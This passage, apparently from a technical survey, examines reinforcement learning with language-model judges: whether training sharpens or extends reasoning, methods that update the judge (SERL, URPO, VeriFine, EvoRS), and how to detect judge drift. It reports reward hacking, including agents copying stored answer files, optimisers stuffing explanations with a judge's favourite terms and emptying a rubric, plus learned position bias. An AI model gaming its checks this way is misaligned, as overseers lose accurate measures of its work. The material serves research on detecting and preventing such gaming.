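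*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the simplest version of the argument. Training with an answer checker raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers tried to reproduce this gain without training by sampling the original model's more probable responses even more often. A response that had been twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. This gave no consistent improvement on competition problems. However, the sampling method also produced more responses with no final answer, so flaws in the method may explain part of the failure.

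In another test, the original model wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the next token wherever their first choices differed. These choices made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The trained model therefore contributed something more specific than a general increase in certainty, although the original model could write most of a successful solution by itself.

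Other experiments suggest that training can sometimes do more than sharpen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved its results with both one attempt and 32. When the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened it. Strozzi also cites ProRL, which trained a model for much longer on varied tasks, after which it reportedly solved problems that the starting model never solved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training usually fails to go beyond the starting model because the problems that model never solves provide no successful trace to reinforce.

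These comparisons depend on how many attempts the researchers allow. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns against treating success within many attempts as a perfect measure of what a model can do. For example, a model that keeps guessing on a multiple-choice question will eventually give the right answer.

The positive results also used information that a self-judging loop lacks, such as an answer checker. They show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but not that the model's own judgements are enough to do this. A model that checks its work by calculation or by running code is a partial exception, because a correctly performed check can reveal that an answer the model favoured is wrong.

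## Updating the judge during training

Some developers retrain or rewrite the judge while the policy learns, because the policy's outputs gradually stop resembling those the judge was built for. According to *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric (2026)*, a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the policy improves, because the policy's outputs for a prompt become closer in quality and therefore harder to compare. The policy may also start making new kinds of error.

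*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, a study of driving models by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026; not the *Reasoning Arena* team), shows how much less reliable a judge can become as the policy changes. The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the starting policy's outputs, but only 0.07 on difficult cases from a later policy. The second figure exaggerates the decline, because the researchers chose those cases partly for disagreements between the judge and people.

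Updating the judge can improve training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot-training method that refits its reward model to the policy's own attempts between rounds. On two real tasks, this raised the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points more than keeping the reward model fixed. But an updated judge may apply a different standard, so a rise in rewards after an update could mean that the policy improved or that the judge became more lenient. Whether an update helps depends largely on where the judge's corrections come from.

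### The judge's own consistency

Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, trained Qwen3-8B both to write responses and to judge them, with no outside signal. For each prompt, the model writes four responses and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. This gives 24 judgments. In its writing role, which the paper calls the actor, the model earns for response i

$$R_A(i) = \frac{\text{judgments won by } i}{24}$$

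The paper calls this reward Copeland-style, but it is a win rate because it counts every judgment rather than just each pair's majority. Each response appears in only 12 judgments, so the highest possible reward is 1/2, but this constant factor doesn't matter because GRPO rescales the rewards.

A win counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and shorter winners earn more. When Ou and colleagues removed this rule, the average summary soon exceeded 1,000 tokens, compared with about 600 with the rule.

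The same judgments also train the judge. Each one earns

$$R_J = \text{sign}\big(R_A(\text{winner}) - R_A(\text{loser})\big)$$

This is +1 if the chosen response also ranks higher overall, −1 if it ranks lower and 0 if the two are tied.

On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Without the judge's reward it reached only 54.50%, so training the judge accounted for most of the gain. The trained model also beat the original in 62.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.5% on stories, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

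However, a consistent judge can still be wrong. Suppose responses X and Y both beat the other two every time, and X is better than Y, but the judge prefers Y in three of their four comparisons. If its remaining judgments are consistent, Y ranks first. The three judgments for Y then receive a reward of +1, and the one for X receives −1. After GRPO's rescaling, the judgment for X has an advantage of −4.8 and every other judgment has +0.2. Training therefore strengthens the judge's existing preferences, much as majority voting strengthens a policy's most common answer.

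A judge rewarded for consistency can learn position bias. If it saw every pair in only one order, it could always choose the second response and be perfectly consistent. The last response would win all its comparisons, and the one before it would win all but those against the last, so every judgment would agree with the resulting ranking. When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order, the judge developed a preference for the second position and the win rate fell to 54.01%. Swapping removes the reward for this bias because every response then wins half its comparisons, but it does not help against a consistent preference for, say, a confident tone.

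SERL's reported gains came within a few dozen updates. Shafayat and colleagues' self-training runs improved for hundreds of updates before they collapsed, so the SERL experiments are too short to show whether the judge's standard would hold with longer training.

### Known answers and stored rankings

A developer can keep the judge anchored by continuing to train it on examples with outside labels. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, trained one model on batches that mix three kinds of task:

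- Mathematics and programming problems, which an answer checker scores.
- Sets of existing responses that people or other models have already ranked. The model scores the responses and earns a reward for putting them in the right order.
- Open-ended prompts, for which the model writes eight responses, scores them all in one prompt and uses its own scores as the rewards.

The reward for the ranking task is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. With four responses and one pair in the wrong order, it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The open-ended prompts are added to training only after 100 updates, when the model has had some practice at judging.

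Lu and colleagues compared this with ordinary GRPO, in which a separately trained judge with fixed parameters scored the open-ended responses. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Separate judge | URPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.24 | 44.84 |
| MATH-500 | 74.80 | 77.40 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12.08 | 16.46 |
| RewardBench (accuracy as a judge) | 83.55 | 85.15 |

The score of 85.15 in the last row comes from a version of URPO trained without any self-judged tasks, while the other rows describe a different URPO model. The version in the last row scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval 2, so the table does not show that one model became both the better writer and the better judge.

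The comparison also does not isolate the effect of updating the judge. Only URPO's policy practised ranking responses, and this practice may have helped by itself. Lu and colleagues did not test a URPO model with its judge frozen partway through training. The AIME gain is fewer than three of 60 problems. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, training with the separate judge gave a slightly higher AIME score (22.50 versus 21.25).

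The outside rankings were clearly necessary for good judging. Without them, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, only about five points above the untrained model's 57.22. But the ranked responses came from other models and stayed the same throughout training, so while they can stop the judge from forgetting how to rank such responses, they cannot teach it to recognise an exploit that the policy has just found.

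### The policy's latest failures

Zhou, Luo and colleagues correct the judge using the current policy's outputs. Their system, VeriFine, trains an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that receives a road scene, explains what the car should do and plans a path. The judge receives the scene but no reference explanation. It checks whether the planned action follows the driving instruction and is safe, and whether the explanation is based on visible evidence, covers everything relevant and gives the right causes.

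Claude Opus 5 applies these criteria using a written rubric, but it takes about 21 seconds per output, which is too slow for training. A 2-billion-parameter model therefore learns to reproduce its verdicts, taking 0.07 seconds per output.

Every 150 updates, the system compares the judge's rewards with the scores of a separate evaluator that never changes. The judge may need correction if the evaluator's scores have stopped improving, or if the judge's scores and the evaluator's have changed by different amounts. An agent then collects outputs from the latest policy that are hard for the judge to assess, and people score them. The agent rewrites the rubric until the judge's scores agree better with the human scores, then brings the remaining disagreements back to the annotators, who can correct the rubric or revise their own scores. A new rubric must improve agreement on the new cases without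 reducing it much on the old ones.

After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting policy with the same amount of data and the same number of updates, so the improvement comes from the judge and the choice of training data, not from longer training. The starting policy scored 60.56 on the fixed evaluator.

| Source of the reward | Random training data | Data selected with the judge |
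|---|---|---|
| Judge after round 1 | 58.71 | 67.30 |
| Judge after round 2 | 65.32 | 70.59 |
| Judge after round 3 | 68.53 | 71.61 |
| The fixed evaluator itself | 64.03 | 67.70 |

The middle column is the best evidence that updating the judge helped, because only the judge changed from round to round. With random data, the first judge made the policy worse, and the third judge's policy scored almost ten points higher than the first judge's.

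The fixed evaluator is only partly independent of the judge. It compares each explanation with one that experts have verified, but it learned to score from three large models that applied the same kind of rubric as the judge. A policy could therefore score higher with both by learning what the rubric rewards. However, policies trained directly on the evaluator's scores did worse on that evaluator than those trained with the third judge, so the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

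The planned path can be checked without a rubric. Its average distance from the path a human driver took barely fell, from 2.139 to 2.117 metres. This is little evidence of better driving, but it doesn't refute the gain in explanations, because several paths can be reasonable in the same scene.

### Changing how scores become rewards

An accurate judge can still produce a bad reward if the rule that combines its scores is wrong. Suppose a response earns 0.9 on each of five criteria but contains invented statistics. Adding a sixth criterion for factual support, on which the response scores 0, lowers the average only to 0.75. Multiplying the original average by the new score would lower the reward to 0.

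*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward system's criteria, its scoring methods and the rule that combines them, but keeps the same scoring model, Qwen3.5-27B. Every five training updates, an agent built on GPT-5.4 examines recent outputs and how they were rewarded, looks for a fault and proposes several repairs. The current system and each proposed version then score the same recent outputs. A program rejects versions that fail to run, give responses scores that are too similar or do clear damage elsewhere. The best remaining version replaces the current system only if it is better.

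Three outside models evaluated the resulting 4-billion-parameter policies on writing and roleplay:

| Reward system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final EvoRS system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In the fourth row, the most informative control, the policy trained with EvoRS's final rules from the beginning and scored slightly below the starting policy on roleplay. This suggests that EvoRS did not simply find a better set of rules, since those rules should then have worked at least as well from the start. The final rules may suit only the mistakes of a policy that trained under the earlier ones. On writing, the trained policies' scores differ little.

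Li and colleagues also counted outputs that matched known kinds of reward hacking, using categories hidden from the agent. On writing tasks, the rate was 6.5% with EvoRS and 14.7% with the fixed rubrics, although both control versions had slightly lower rates than EvoRS (6.0% and 5.4%). The researchers drew up the categories from the starting policy's outputs, so the audit could miss exploits that appeared only during training.

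A fixed schedule may update the reward system too early or too late. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) instead switches from training the policy to revising the rubric when rewards stay saturated, and switches back when the revisions stop helping.

### The case for fixed checks

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that improving the judge is the wrong goal and that a judge should only advise, leaving decisions to fixed checks that arguments cannot influence. The report draws on months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. These systems change a model's instructions rather than its parameters, but like training, they repeat whatever earns a higher score.

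Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, though the list has twelve entries. These are among the clearest:

- An optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real ratings, and the system chose the empty rubric as the winner.
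- Agents found stored answer files and copied from them, scoring 100% on a set of contracts. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%.
- A data-processing fault reversed some labels. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the instructions because they disagreed with the labels.
- An optimiser filled explanations with a judge's favourite terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

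Rewriting the judge's rubric also failed to fix the judge. Over four rounds of changes, its exact agreement with reference scores for 54 code directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, with no change to the rubric.

In Wahi's design, a program first checks each proposed change for problems such as too many edits or instructions to read files. A language model then reviews the change but cannot overrule a rejection. The system keeps the change only if the pass rate doesn't fall when it reruns the tests. It also includes a test case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score signals cheating. Over about fifty rounds, these safeguards were triggered 13 times. In six of those, the reviewing model had approved a change that made performance worse, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

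This is good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how common they are or how much the safeguards help. It is one practitioner's account of systems that outsiders cannot inspect, all using one family of models. Most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, each result came from a single run, and no comparable system ran without the safeguards. A model also supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories.

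Some of the examples count against relying on fixed checks, because ordinary programs, not a judge, produced both the default score of 3 and the reversed labels. For tasks with free-form answers, a judge still decides whether each test passes, and therefore which changes are kept. A fixed check also needs something definite to test, such as an answer the judge commits to first, so it can't rank two sound proofs by clarity.

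### Is progress measured outside the loop?

A rising reward is weak evidence of progress if training can change the judge that gives it. The methods differ in whether they also use a standard that training cannot change:

| Method | Source of the judge's correction | Fixed standard used during training | Final measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | Agreement with its own ranking | None | AlpacaEval 2 and GPT-4o |
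| URPO | Known answers and stored rankings | The same answers and rankings | Benchmarks, including mathematics |
| VeriFine | Human scores on recent failures | Separate evaluator | The same evaluator on new scenes |
| EvoRS | An agent's diagnosis of recent outputs | None | Three outside models and hidden audits |

All four have a final measure that training did not change, so none of the reported gains is just a judge giving higher scores. But SERL and EvoRS apply theirs only after training, when it is too late to correct a judge that has gone wrong. VeriFine's evaluator can reveal a problem during training, but it also influences when the judge changes, so it is a less independent test at the end.

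Most of these final measures use a language model as the grader, which a policy can fool even if it never trained on that grader's verdicts. The exceptions are the mathematics benchmarks in URPO and the path error in VeriFine. But an answer checker already supplied the reward for mathematics, so those benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether the judge improved.

### Comparing two versions of a judge

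Changing the judge does not necessarily disrupt GRPO. If the same version scores every response in a group, adding a constant to all the scores leaves the advantages unchanged. The change causes problems when a developer compares rewards from before and after it.

Let $J_1(\pi_1)$ be the old judge's average score for the old policy's outputs, and $J_2(\pi_2)$ the new judge's average for the new policy's. The difference has two parts:

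$$J_2(\pi_2) - J_1(\pi_1) = \underbrace{J_2(\pi_2) - J_2(\pi_1)}_{\text{change in the policy}} + \underbrace{J_2(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_1)}_{\text{change in the judge}}$$

Suppose the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.72 after a judge update, but the new judge gives the old outputs an average of 0.70. By the new judge's standard, the policy improved by only 0.02. Rewards stored before an update are likewise not comparable with new ones, so one robot-training method in the survey of physical AI recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

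If a judge's scores on a fixed set of outputs change, the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge rescore such a set, labeled by humans, at regular intervals. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), upgrading a judge within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of five such shifts.

The average alone can hide important changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends different responses to three kinds of change. For example, suppose the old judge gave three outputs scores of 4, 6 and 8:

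| New scores | What changed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 7, 9 | Every score rose by 1 | Subtract 1 |
| 7, 5, 9 | The order changed | Score all earlier outputs again |
| 7, 7, 7 | The judge no longer separates the outputs | Do not use the new judge |

With a pairwise judge, the average win rate within a group is 1/2 for every version of the judge, so it cannot be used to detect a change between versions. The developer has to run both versions on a fixed set of pairs and measure how often their verdicts differ. Some verdicts would differ even if the same version judged the pairs twice, so the right comparison is the rate of differences between repeated runs of one version.

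A changed verdict may be a correction or a new mistake, so the fixed set needs reliable labels. A new version of the judge can also be better on some outputs and worse on others. *JET* (2026) compared an original judge with a revised one on the same attempts by software agents. The revised judge's error was about a quarter lower on partly successful attempts, but the original was more accurate on complete failures.

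The fixed set also has to stay out of the judge's training data, or the judge may learn the right scores for those items. The set goes out of date as the policy changes. VeriFine's first judge would have looked reliable on the early outputs while failing on the later ones. A developer can add newly labelled outputs in each round, as VeriFine does, and keep the old ones so that versions of the judge can be compared on a common set.
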